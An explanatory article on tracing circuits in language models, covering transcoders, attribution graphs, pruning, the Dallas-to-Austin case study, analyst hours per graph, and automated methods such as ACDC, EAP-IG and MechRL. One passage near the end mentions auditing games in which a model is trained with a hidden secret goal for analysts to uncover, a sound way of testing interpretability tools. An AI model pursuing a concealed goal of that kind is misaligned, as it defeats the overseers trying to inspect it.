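# What programs do and what analysts do in tracing language-model circuits

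## The steps from a prompt to an explained circuit

Circuit analysis is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. It tries to explain how a language model produced a particular output by finding the circuit responsible, which is the subset of the model's components, and the links between them, that accounts for the behaviour. Software can measure how strongly one component affects another. Someone then has to work out what the components represent and how they produce the output together. Researchers did almost all of this work until late 2025, and programs have since begun to take over parts of it.

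A language model reads text as tokens (words, word fragments or special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. Circuit analysts study transformers, which have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use large collections of neurons to process the information at each position.

A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Most circuit analysts therefore work with features instead of individual neurons. A feature is a unit of internal activity, usually learned by an auxiliary network, that tends to respond to one recognisable kind of input or promote one kind of output. For example, one feature might be active on the word "digital" and another just before the name of a state capital.

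### From features to an attribution graph

The auxiliary network is usually a transcoder, which imitates a model's MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at once. Training penalises it for differing from the real MLP output and for using too many features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to several later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the one that researchers at Anthropic built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024. This transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it failed to reproduce a good deal of the MLP layers' output.

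Putting the transcoder's features in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model. On its own this is a rough stand-in. For a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. (They had kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the dull cases.)

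To make the replacement model match the original on one prompt, researchers add error nodes. An error node stands for the part of the original model's activity that the features fail to reproduce, and nobody can interpret it. Researchers also fix the attention patterns and some scaling factors at the values the original model computed on that prompt. The replacement model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently, so researchers treat what they find in it as a hypothesis about the original model.

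Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it can trace what information moved from one token position to another, but it cannot explain why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this limit with an acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promoted their own letter. The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it matters mainly through the attention patterns, which their method does not explain.

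With the corrected replacement model in hand, software can compute an attribution graph. This is a graph for one prompt whose nodes are tokens, features, error nodes and possible outputs, and whose edges show how much each node contributed to another. The weight of an edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between the two. To take made-up numbers, a "Dallas" feature with activity 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "Texas" feature contributes 2 to it. Because attention and the other nonlinear parts stay fixed, such contributions simply add up: the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. An analyst can start at the output, ask what fed it, ask the same of each contributor, and so on back to the prompt. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so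 a trail that leads into one stops there.

### Seven steps

The first step is to train the transcoder, which can then be reused for every prompt studied later. The steps for analyzing a single prompt are as follows.

1. Choose a prompt and a target output, usually the next token that the model produces.
2. Compute the attribution graph for that prompt and output.
3. Prune the graph, removing the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.
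4. Label the remaining features with short descriptions of what they represent or do.
5. Group features that play a similar role into supernodes, and name the groups.
6. Propose a mechanism, that is, an account of how the groups lead from the prompt to the output.
7. Test the mechanism by intervention: change the activity of chosen features in the running model and observe the effect.

Pruning makes the middle steps possible, because even a short prompt can yield a graph with millions of edges. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the analyst still has a lot to read. Labeling, grouping and looking for a mechanism tend to overlap, since an analyst who has named two or three groups will look at how they connect before deciding what to read next.

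Anyone can now try this on a small open model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library and a web interface hosted by Neuronpedia, an interpretability site. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain that the software computes and prunes the graph, and the user interprets it. The user clicks on a node to see what feeds it and what it feeds, reads the texts on which the feature is most active, and writes a label. The user also pins the nodes that seem to matter and groups those that seem to do the same job.

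### The Dallas prompt, worked by hand

The best example to learn from comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), and later automated systems have adopted it as a test case. The analysts gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model assigned "Austin" a probability of 98%. It might have worked in two steps, as a person probably would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Or it might have met a similar sentence in training and memorised the answer. The output would be the same either way, so the analysts computed the attribution graph.

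The analysts then went through the features. For each one, the interface showed sample texts on which it was most active and the tokens it most directly promoted. Four features were most active on the exact word "capital". Another was also active in questions about state capitals and in a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong, and one more responded to words for "capital" in several languages. These are not quite the same concept, but they all seemed to do the same thing for this prompt, so the analysts put them, with a few others, into one supernode called "capital".

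The "Texas" supernode involved a similar judgement. Its features responded to various contexts about Texas, but none was specific to Dallas or Austin. One was active on text about Texas law and government. Law was irrelevant to the question, so the analysts ignored that aspect and counted the feature as another sign of Texas.

Other features were easier to understand by the tokens they promoted. The strongest direct effect of one feature was to promote the token "Austin", so the analysts put it in a supernode called "say Austin", although it was active on landmarks in central Texas and might otherwise have been given a label about tourism or geography. A "say X" feature promotes X as the next output, rather than representing X in the text already read. The analysts could not rely on promoted tokens alone, because features in early layers work mostly through other features and their direct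 effects on the output mean little. To decide whether something was an output feature, they also considered the texts on which it was active and its place in the graph.

The "say a capital" supernode shows why it matters to check when a feature is active as well as which tokens it promotes. One of its features promoted the names of U.S. state capitals. A second tended to promote the names of countries' capitals but was most active on lists of U.S. states and their capitals. A third promoted seemingly unrelated tokens, so someone looking only at promoted tokens would have left it out. The analysts included it because it was often active just before the name of a country's capital.

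After the "Dallas" and "state" groups were added, the analysts used the graph to trace how the model reached "Austin". The "Dallas" features, with a little help from the "state" features, activated the "Texas" features. Separately, the "capital" features activated the "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly raised the probability of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features. Besides this two-step path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the graph had a shortcut edge directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

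So in the proposed mechanism, the model took the intermediate step and also had a direct association between the two cities that pushed towards the same answer. At this stage, the claim applied only to the replacement model. The analysts then suppressed and swapped these groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, and the results broadly agreed.

The diagram is much simpler than the graph behind it. For instance, Lindsey and colleagues noticed a feature in a late layer that pushed against "Austin" just when "Austin" was the likely next token. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. The example is also one of the method's successes. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from among those.

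In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint overview by several research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker open model, with "Texas" features leading to "say Austin" features and shortcuts running alongside. They also note that every attribution graph traces what happened on a single prompt, so it can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin without showing how the model stores facts about capitals in general.

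### Who did what in the Dallas analysis

Software and analysts divided the seven steps between them roughly as follows.

| Step | Software | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Choose prompt and target | | Picked the prompt and the question behind it |
| Compute the graph | Did all of it, given a trained transcoder | |
| Prune | Removed nodes and edges of low influence | Chose the pruning settings |
| Label | Collected sample texts and promoted tokens; sometimes offered a draft label | Read the evidence and settled the label |
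| Group | Added up the edges between groups | Decided which features belonged together |
| Propose a mechanism | Displayed the graph and its links | Read off the paths and judged which mattered |
| Intervene | Ran the altered model | Chose which groups to change, and by how much |

Ameisen and colleagues labeled and grouped by hand, but they also tried using programs for both steps. They sometimes started from labels that a program had written, but generally found human labels more reliable. They also experimented with automatic clustering, but no method they tried could produce the range of groupings they needed. That was in March 2025, and the labeling and grouping rows of the table have changed most since then.

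### Work on each graph and work on a program

Changing one word of the prompt can mean repeating much of the human work. For their swapping experiment, Lindsey and colleagues needed features for another state, so they replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" and repeated the analysis to find a "California" group. Some of the earlier work presumably carries over, because a feature that appears in both graphs can keep its label, but groups are harder to reuse. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered. In a prompt about digital cameras, the differences between those features might matter too.

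Someone has to repeat this kind of labeling and grouping for each new prompt's graph, and a full annotation takes one to two researcher-hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). People do other work only once, while designing a system, which then applies their decisions to any number of graphs.

For their own system, Patel and colleagues wrote detailed instructions on what makes a useful supernode and gave them to a language model, GPT-5 mini, which labels and groups the features of each graph. One instruction is that a group of output features may contain only output features. Another is to use the prompt to decide how fine the groups should be, so that on the Dallas question the neighbouring Southern states might share a group while Texas has its own. The Anthropic analysts made much the same judgements by eye, but Patel and colleagues had to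 make them in advance and put them into words.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as "fully automated". The system groups components with a clustering algorithm and has language models describe the groups, so nobody needs to read the components one at a time. But the researchers decided beforehand that the Members of a group should play similar roles, that no single group should contain most of the graph, and that components that push the output in opposite directions should stay apart. They also set the number of groups by hand. "Fully automated" therefore describes only how the system processes an individual graph once people have made those choices.

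The division of work between program and analyst can also differ from step to step within a single system. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, take a computed graph from Neuronpedia and have a language model write four or five short test sentences related to the prompt. Fixed rules then sort the features by how they respond to those sentences. After pilot analyses, the researchers chose the four roles the rules can assign and the thresholds between them. Because each assignment traces back to a particular threshold, an analyst can check and edit it. Checking and editing still require work on each graph, but the analyst starts from a draft.

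Decisions built into a program affect every graph, including kinds its designers did not anticipate. When Patel and colleagues ran their system on arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier research had found. Analysts at Anthropic had adapted their approach for the same kind of prompt in 2025. In addition to using the standard sample texts, they plotted each feature's activity across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots showed that some features tracked the last digit and others the rough size of the answer.

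## How many hours analysts report

Published estimates of how long an analyst needs to understand one attribution graph run from about one hour to a few hours. Practitioners made these estimates from experience, without timing anyone, and most of them originated with one team at Anthropic. One researcher, Giuseppe Birardi, spent several days on a single graph.

### Where the figures come from

The oldest figures date from 27 March 2025, when Anthropic released its two circuit-tracing papers. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that understanding the circuits the researchers could see took "a few hours of human effort", even on prompts of only tens of words.

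In one of the papers, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that when the method works, a trained analyst can pick out the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Testing can take longer.

Lindsey and colleagues judged that using attribution graphs took "drastically less" time than starting a research project from scratch. With the graphs, researchers do a lot of work at the start, and each analysis is then fairly easy. The alternative is to guess a mechanism and then devise a test for it. The total time then depends on how many guesses the researcher needs and how long each test takes, so a mechanism that is hard to guess can take very long to find. Lindsey and colleagues gave no hours for this approach, so the size of the saving is unknown.

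Anthropic, by contrast, mentioned the hours as a limitation. Models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and the company said that analysing these would require a better method and perhaps help from AI in making sense of the results. The two estimates are compatible, since an hour or two of reading plus some testing could easily come to a few hours, but Anthropic did not say which steps its figure included.

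Patel and colleagues take their figure of "one to two researcher-hours" for fully annotating a graph from Lindsey and colleagues, who said only that the overall picture is usually clear by then. An analyst can reach that point with most of the features still unlabeled.

Birardi and Paulo report that an experienced circuit tracer needs about two hours per prompt, citing a 2025 video panel that Neuronpedia hosted with Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen, Tom McGrath and Neel Nanda. Lindsey and Ameisen were lead contributors to Anthropic's papers, so this figure probably rests on much the same experience as the estimates in those papers. The similar numbers in the three papers are closer to one repeated estimate than to three independent findings.

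Birardi spent several days on the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B. The prompt had eight words, and the pruned graph had 80 nodes. He printed out the features' activity and annotated it by hand, checking his notes against Neuronpedia's pages on the same features. His account is weak evidence about how long routine annotation takes, because "several days" is hard to convert into hours and he was also looking for a better way to interpret graphs, which led to the probe-prompting method. It does suggest that the work can take much longer for someone who is still deciding how to do it.

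| Estimate | Who made it | Model | Prompt length | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few hours | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Tens of words | Understanding the visible circuit; steps not specified |
| One to two hours | Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not given | Reading a graph until the overall picture is clear, without testing |
| One to two hours | Patel and colleagues, citing the estimate above | Not given | Not given | "Fully annotating" a graph |
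| About two hours | Neuronpedia panel, as cited by Birardi and Paulo | Not given | Not given | Manual reading by an experienced analyst |
| Several days | Birardi | Gemma-2-2B | Eight words | Annotating by hand while developing a method |

### What an analyst can do in two hours

Nobody could label every feature of a large pruned graph in two hours. Some of the graphs that Patel and colleagues used had about 585 features, which would leave an average of 12 seconds per feature, hardly enough to read the sample texts, let alone write a label. They also used more heavily pruned graphs with 40 to 80 features. One to two hours would allow between 45 seconds and three minutes for each of those features, which is more believable.

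In practice, analysts leave much of a graph ungrouped. Patel and colleagues compared their system with 15 hand-annotated graphs, in which annotators put an average of about 34 features into six or seven groups. If each graph took one to two hours, that would be roughly two to four minutes per grouped feature, including any time spent on features they left out. Patel and colleagues do not say how long the 15 graphs took, so this calculation shows only that one to two hours per graph is plausible.

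Leaving features out is often reasonable. Lindsey and colleagues call many active features "boring" because they do something necessary but obvious. When a model adds two numbers, for example, many features represent only that the text is about maths, and many others make it more likely that the output will be a number. An analyst who wants to know how the model arrived at 95 rather than 94 can pass over both kinds quickly.

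The estimates are best read as the time needed to answer a specific question about a graph, such as whether the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step in producing "Austin". Describing the whole graph would take far longer and would still not fully describe the model. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation on short, simple prompts.

### Work that the estimates leave out

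The estimates of one to two hours are for a trained analyst who already has a finished graph. Someone must first train the transcoder, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that a cross-layer transcoder can require significant up-front cost and effort. People who study small open models can often skip this step because several groups have published transcoders for these models.

Analysts also have to learn the interface. Lindsey and colleagues call theirs fairly complex and say it takes some time to become proficient with. The published estimates are for analysts who are already proficient, and nobody has published one for a typical beginner.

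Analysts test their understanding of a graph after they have worked it out. Lindsey and colleagues say that testing can take more time, but they don't say how much. They then had to reduce each graph to a diagram that other people could follow, which meant deciding what else to leave out.

A published finding also tends to need more than one graph. The experiment that swapped Texas for California required a second analysis, of the Oakland prompt. In another case study, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming couplets, often activates features for a possible rhyme word before it starts the second line. They found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They had to examine a number of poems to learn that, so the hours for any single graph would understate the work.

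A few hours per graph becomes a serious limit when models write long answers, because a graph usually explains only one output token. At two hours per graph, explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Analysts would need less time in practice, because they could skip the many uninteresting tokens and reuse labels from earlier graphs.

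### Hours per useful case

Most of the prompts an analyst tries may yield nothing useful. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of theirs, though they say this share is difficult to quantify precisely. If every prompt takes two hours, an analyst would spend about eight hours for each useful case, including six on failures. At one hour per prompt, the total would be four hours.

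This arithmetic assumes that failures take as long as successes. The published estimates do not tell us whether that is true, because Lindsey and colleagues gave their one to two hours only for cases where the method works. If a success takes *s* hours and a failure takes *f* hours, then

hours per useful case = s + 3f

Suppose a success takes two hours. One success and three failures then take 3.5 hours in total if the analyst gives up on each failure after half an hour, and 14 hours if each failure takes four hours.

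A failed analysis could take less time than a successful one, or more. In a good graph, the key mechanisms can show up within ten minutes, so an experienced analyst might abandon a graph that still makes no sense after half an hour. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the missing piece might be in the next feature. An analyst might also label the features, group them and propose a sensible mechanism, then find that the interventions do not have the predicted effects. That failure would take the full two hours plus the time spent testing.

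The success rate may not carry over to other work either. It describes one team's experience with one model, and the team itself decided what counted as satisfying. Someone studying a different model, or trying only prompts similar to ones that have worked before, could do much better or worse. Eight hours is a reasonable figure for planning, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Replications and automated help

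In their joint overview of the field, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. These replications might provide better figures for analysts' hours, but the overview describes the software and the circuits without reporting how long anyone took to read a graph.

One of these replications also shows why hours from different teams would be hard to compare. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had already worked out part of the mechanism, so the team knew what to look for. Instead of grouping features into supernodes, they used a ranking to select up to 160 influential features, measured what those features did across about 100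 versions of the prompt, and picked out the clearest ones by hand. The description of their method does not include hours. Any total would leave out grouping, which takes up much of an analyst's time in other studies, and would include a step that most studies do not have.

Software can already produce graphs much faster than people can read them. According to the joint overview, published in 2025, users had already generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. At one to two hours each, reading them all would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours. The automated systems of 2026 are meant to reduce this work, but their designers have mostly reported the programs' running costs and performance, not how much time people still spend.

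Patel and colleagues used their system to annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text, which would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours by hand at the rate they quote. A language model then chose 10 of the graphs for people to review, and the reviewers found two of them interesting. At two hours per graph, the review would have taken 20 hours, or 10 hours per interesting graph. The reviewers probably needed less time because the features already had labels and groups, but the paper does not say how long they took. This figure is not comparable with the eight hours above, because the prompts were snippets of Wikipedia text rather than questions an analyst had chosen, and an interesting graph is only the start of an explanation.

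Birardi and Paulo likewise say that their method reduces human labour, but they do not measure by how much. They report that the program takes 14 to 24 minutes per case on a single graphics processor, but not how long a person then spends checking and editing the groups, or how long it took to adjust the thresholds on pilot graphs. Comparing those minutes with the panel's two hours would therefore exaggerate the saving.

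A proper comparison would require timing analysts with and without such help. In the joint overview, Lindsey and colleagues list this kind of measurement as an open question. They propose comparing tools by how long it takes to get from first noticing a new behaviour to finding and validating a correct explanation. This would cover more of the work than current estimates, which mostly stop when the analyst feels they understand the behaviour.

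It would also require a way to know that an explanation is correct. The overview suggests building on auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden property, such as a secret goal, and others try to discover it. Because the organisers know what the property is, they can tell when an analyst has found it and how long it took. They can also count the analysts who never find it, whose hours are missing from published estimates.

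## Finding and pruning the graph

Researchers had automated the search for relevant components by 2023, well before they automated the grouping of features into supernodes. The first programs searched by intervention, altering one connection, running the model, and checking whether the output changed. Later methods replaced most of those runs with a calculation, and attribution graphs come from that later work.

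### ACDC

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) first described how researchers had been finding circuits by hand. Researchers choose a behaviour, collect prompts that produce it, and pick a metric for how strongly the model shows it. They choose how finely to divide the model into units, such as attention heads and MLP layers or single neurons. They then intervene on the model many times to remove every component and connection that the behaviour does not need, and repeat the process with slightly different prompts or units until the explanation satisfies them.

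One of these hand studies examined how GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model gives higher probability to endings above 17, so the metric was the probability of those endings minus the probability of the rest. The researchers wrote corrupted prompts in which the starting year ended in 01, which ruled out almost no endings. They could then copy a component's activity from a corrupted run into a normal run. If the model no longer gave higher probability to later years, that component had carried information about the 17.

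ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, automates this series of interventions. It treats GPT-2 Small as a graph of attention heads and MLP layers with about 32,000 edges. The program starts at the output and works backwards, testing the edges into each component one at a time. For each test, it replaces what passes along the edge with the activity from a corrupted prompt and runs the model. It removes the edge permanently if

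D(without the edge) − D(with the edge) < τ

Here D is the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining graph. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The user sets the threshold τ, and a larger τ leaves a smaller circuit.

On the war sentences, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Its circuit included all five types of component in the published one. This is a good result, although covering every type is easier than recovering the full set of components.

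Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five behaviours with known circuits. The results depended heavily on the settings, so someone studying an unknown circuit would not know which settings to trust. Two of the behaviours came from tiny transformers that researchers had built to carry out a known algorithm, so the right answer was certain. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activity with values from corrupted inputs, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it used zeros instead. Changing the metric improved results on one task and worsened them on another, and in one case the order in which ACDC tested the edges also affected the result.

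### From interventions to gradients

ACDC is also slow, because each test requires another run of the model. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) applied it to ten behaviours in GPT-2 Small and counted between 3,401 and 19,940 runs for each. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes more computation.

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by using gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the metric would change if a value inside the model changed slightly. The program multiplies that rate by the difference between the normal and corrupted activity to estimate the intervention's effect. A few passes through the model are enough to estimate the effect for every edge.

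The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activity, which is often untrue. A variant called EAP-IG partly corrects for this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the normal input. According to *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), EAP-IG scores produced the best circuits on MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. However, for a simple syllogism, Khadka found that ACDC needed only 108 edges to reproduce the model's predictions closely, while circuits chosen by EAP-IG did not meet the same standard even with 3,000.

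*Finding Transformer Circuits With Edge Pruning* uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. This takes a lot of computation, so *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* first narrows the graph by attribution patching and then prunes the edges that remain. It reports running 46% faster than baseline methods with no loss of accuracy.

All of these methods give the analyst a list of attention heads and MLP layers, each of which may do many unrelated things. Features are easier to interpret, but there are far more of them. Hanna and colleagues note that early work on features set each active feature to zero in turn, which took a lot of compute even for small models.

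Transcoders make the calculation fast, and exact for the replacement model but not for the original model. In the replacement model, each feature's input is a sum of contributions, so a gradient gives the true size of each one instead of an estimate. One backward pass from a feature gives all its incoming edges. The program also needs only one prompt, with no corrupted version for comparison.

### Node influence

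An attribution graph gives the direct contribution of each node to each other node. To prune the graph, a program must also calculate how much each node contributes to the output through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues do this in three steps.

They begin by ignoring signs, so that a contribution of −2 counts as much as one of +2. This keeps features that push against the output as well as those that support it. For each node, they then divide its incoming edges by their total, so that the edges become shares that add up to 1:

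N(t, s) = |A(s→t)| ÷ (sum of |A| over all edges into t)

Finally, they add up the influence over all paths. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If N is the matrix of all the shares, N² contains the total strength of all two-step paths, N³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The right-hand side lets a computer get the whole sum from one matrix inversion. A node's influence is its entry in B for the output. If the graph has several possible outputs, the program averages over them, weighting each by its probability.

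Take a tiny made-up graph for the Dallas prompt. The output "Austin" receives 6 from a "Texas" feature, 2 directly from the token "Dallas" and 2 from an error node, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The "Texas" feature receives 4 from "Dallas" and 1 from the token "state", so its shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The influence of "Dallas" on the output is then

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.68

The same method gives "Texas" an influence of 0.6, the error node 0.2 and "state" 0.12. "Dallas" has the most influence, although its direct edge to "Austin" is only a third as strong as the edge from "Texas". The four numbers add up to 1.6 rather than 1 because influence flowing from "Dallas" through "Texas" is counted at both nodes. Dividing each number by 1.6 gives that node's share of the total.

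Ameisen and colleagues tested node influence by suppressing every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. It predicted the size of the change in the output better than direct edges did, and both did better than the feature's activity alone. Node influence is therefore a reasonable basis for pruning, though it can be inaccurate for individual features.

### Choosing what to keep

The program ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the smallest set that reaches a chosen share of the total influence. For example, five nodes might have shares of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

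| Node | Share of influence | Running total | Kept at 0.7 | Kept at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.85 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.00 | No | No |

A threshold of 0.7 keeps two nodes and one of 0.95 keeps four. When no running total matches the threshold exactly, the pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published for nodes stops just below the threshold instead of just above it, so it keeps one node fewer.

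The program then prunes edges in a similar way. It scores each edge by its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence, so a strong edge into an unimportant node ranks low. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep 80% of the influence for nodes and 98% for edges, which typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. They call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

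### Completeness and replacement

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of nodes' direct inputs that come from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on the inputs of influential nodes.

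In the tiny Dallas graph, the error node has an influence of 0.2, so the replacement score is 0.8. For completeness, 80% of the input to "Austin" has a known source, as does all of the input to "Texas". "Austin" has a weight of 1 and "Texas" a weight of 0.6, which gives

(1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1) ÷ 1.6 = 0.875

Completeness is higher because it gives credit for explaining "Texas" fully even though part of the input to "Austin" is unexplained.

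The gap between the completeness and replacement scores can be much larger in real graphs. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. With single-layer transcoders, completeness was 0.78 but replacement was only 0.37. Single-layer transcoders tend to produce longer paths, and error nodes can contribute at each extra step.

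When someone prunes a graph, the removed nodes count as errors, so the scores also measure what the pruning cost. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt about an invented organisation's acronym:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning at 0.9 instead of 0.95 removes 99 more nodes and lowers completeness by only 0.04. Pruning at 0.8 instead of 0.9 removes another 82 but lowers completeness by 0.13. Because completeness is scored for the whole graph, an analyst cannot tell from it whether the missing part matters to the question. The lost 0.13 might come from features that only detect that the text contains an acronym, or it might include the step the analyst is looking for.

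Graphs of Gemma-2-2B tend to be larger. Birardi and Paulo say that a short factual prompt routinely produces 600 to 5,000 nodes. They requested these graphs at a node threshold of 0.8 and with at most 5,000 features, so the range describes already pruned graphs, although people sometimes treat it as the size of a raw graph. For most of their experiments, they pruned the graphs again, to between 200 and 700 features.

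Patel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for their graphs of about 585 features and at 0.4 for their graphs of 40 to 80 features. They used different prompts at the two thresholds, so the comparison is rough.

The same threshold can produce graphs of very different sizes. At 0.7, the acronym graph had 27 nodes, about a twentieth as many as those of Patel and colleagues. The models, prompts and transcoders all differed. Patel and colleagues used single-layer transcoders, which can repeat the same concept in layer after layer. Ameisen and colleagues saw this in a prompt about Copenhagen, where a single-layer graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer graph, features in the first layer replaced the whole path. An analyst who copies a threshold from another paper should check how many nodes it leaves.

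### MechRL

ACDC and attribution methods start a new search for each behaviour. Khadka's MechRL system uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to test whether a program can learn a search method that carries over from one behaviour to another.

The program, called an agent, works on GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG first reduces the 32,000 edges to the 3,000 with the highest scores. At each step, the agent can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all remaining edges leading out of one component, or stop. It cannot restore removed edges. After each cut, the system runs the model to measure faithfulness, which is 1 if the remaining circuit reproduces the full model's predictions exactly and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. The agent receives reward for removing edges and loses reward if faithfulness falls below a target.

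Khadka trained one agent on twelve behaviours, four versions each of three tasks, and tested it on seven others. Without further training, the agent found circuits with a faithfulness between 0.83 and 0.87 on four of the seven. After a short extra round of training on each behaviour, faithfulness ranged from 0.89 to 0.995 across all seven. Earlier researchers had named the important components for six of the behaviours, and the agent's circuits contained all or nearly all of those components.

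The agent learned something beyond the EAP-IG ranking it was given. Khadka tested this by comparing each of the agent's circuits with one made of the same number of top-scoring edges. The agent's circuit was at least as faithful for nine of ten behaviours. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in the agent's circuit scored too low to be included in the simpler circuit, and deleting them usually reduced faithfulness.

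The agent is not yet a better way to find circuits. ACDC found smaller ones for nine of the ten behaviours, often several times smaller. The exception was "The capital of France is", where ACDC never reached a faithfulness of 0.9 and the agent only reached 0.89. The agent needs about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, against an average of about 8,300 for ACDC in Khadka's comparison, but training it took about 600,000, so it would have to find roughly a hundred circuits to make up the difference. The extra round of training takes another 40,000 runs per behaviour, which eliminates the saving. Khadka claims only that a program can learn to search and reuse what it learned, not that this reduces total computation.

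Khadka also says the system automates "the search alone, not the interpretation". The agent returns several hundred edges between attention heads and MLP layers, and someone still has to work out what those components do.

### What people still set

All of these programs need someone to choose what to explain and how to look for it. A poor choice can remove the relevant feature before an analyst opens the graph, and the finished graph won't show that it is missing.

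When analysts choose a behaviour to study with ACDC, they also have to choose the corrupted prompts. Suppose someone studying the war sentence changed "war" to "strike" but left the year as 1517. The components that read the 17 would have almost the same activity in both runs, so swapping it would hardly affect the output. ACDC would delete their edges, and the circuit would omit the part of the model that handles the year.

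The metric and the target output can have a similar effect. By default, the circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues traces the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. When a model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%, the graph covers only that output, and a feature that supports only the runner-up has no influence. Users can instead trace the difference between two outputs to study why the model ranked one above the other, but the result depends on which alternative they choose. If an analyst compares "Austin" with "Houston", the effects of features that promote every city in Texas may largely cancel out, and pruning could remove the "Texas" step. Comparing "Austin" with "Sacramento" should keep that step.

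The unit of analysis determines what can appear in the graph. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that components that coarser methods identify as important contain many irrelevant neurons, which an analyst working only with whole components would miss. Attribution graphs have finer units, but they leave out how the model directs its attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature active just after option B, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. They had to investigate by hand to find three features that seem to mark correct answers.

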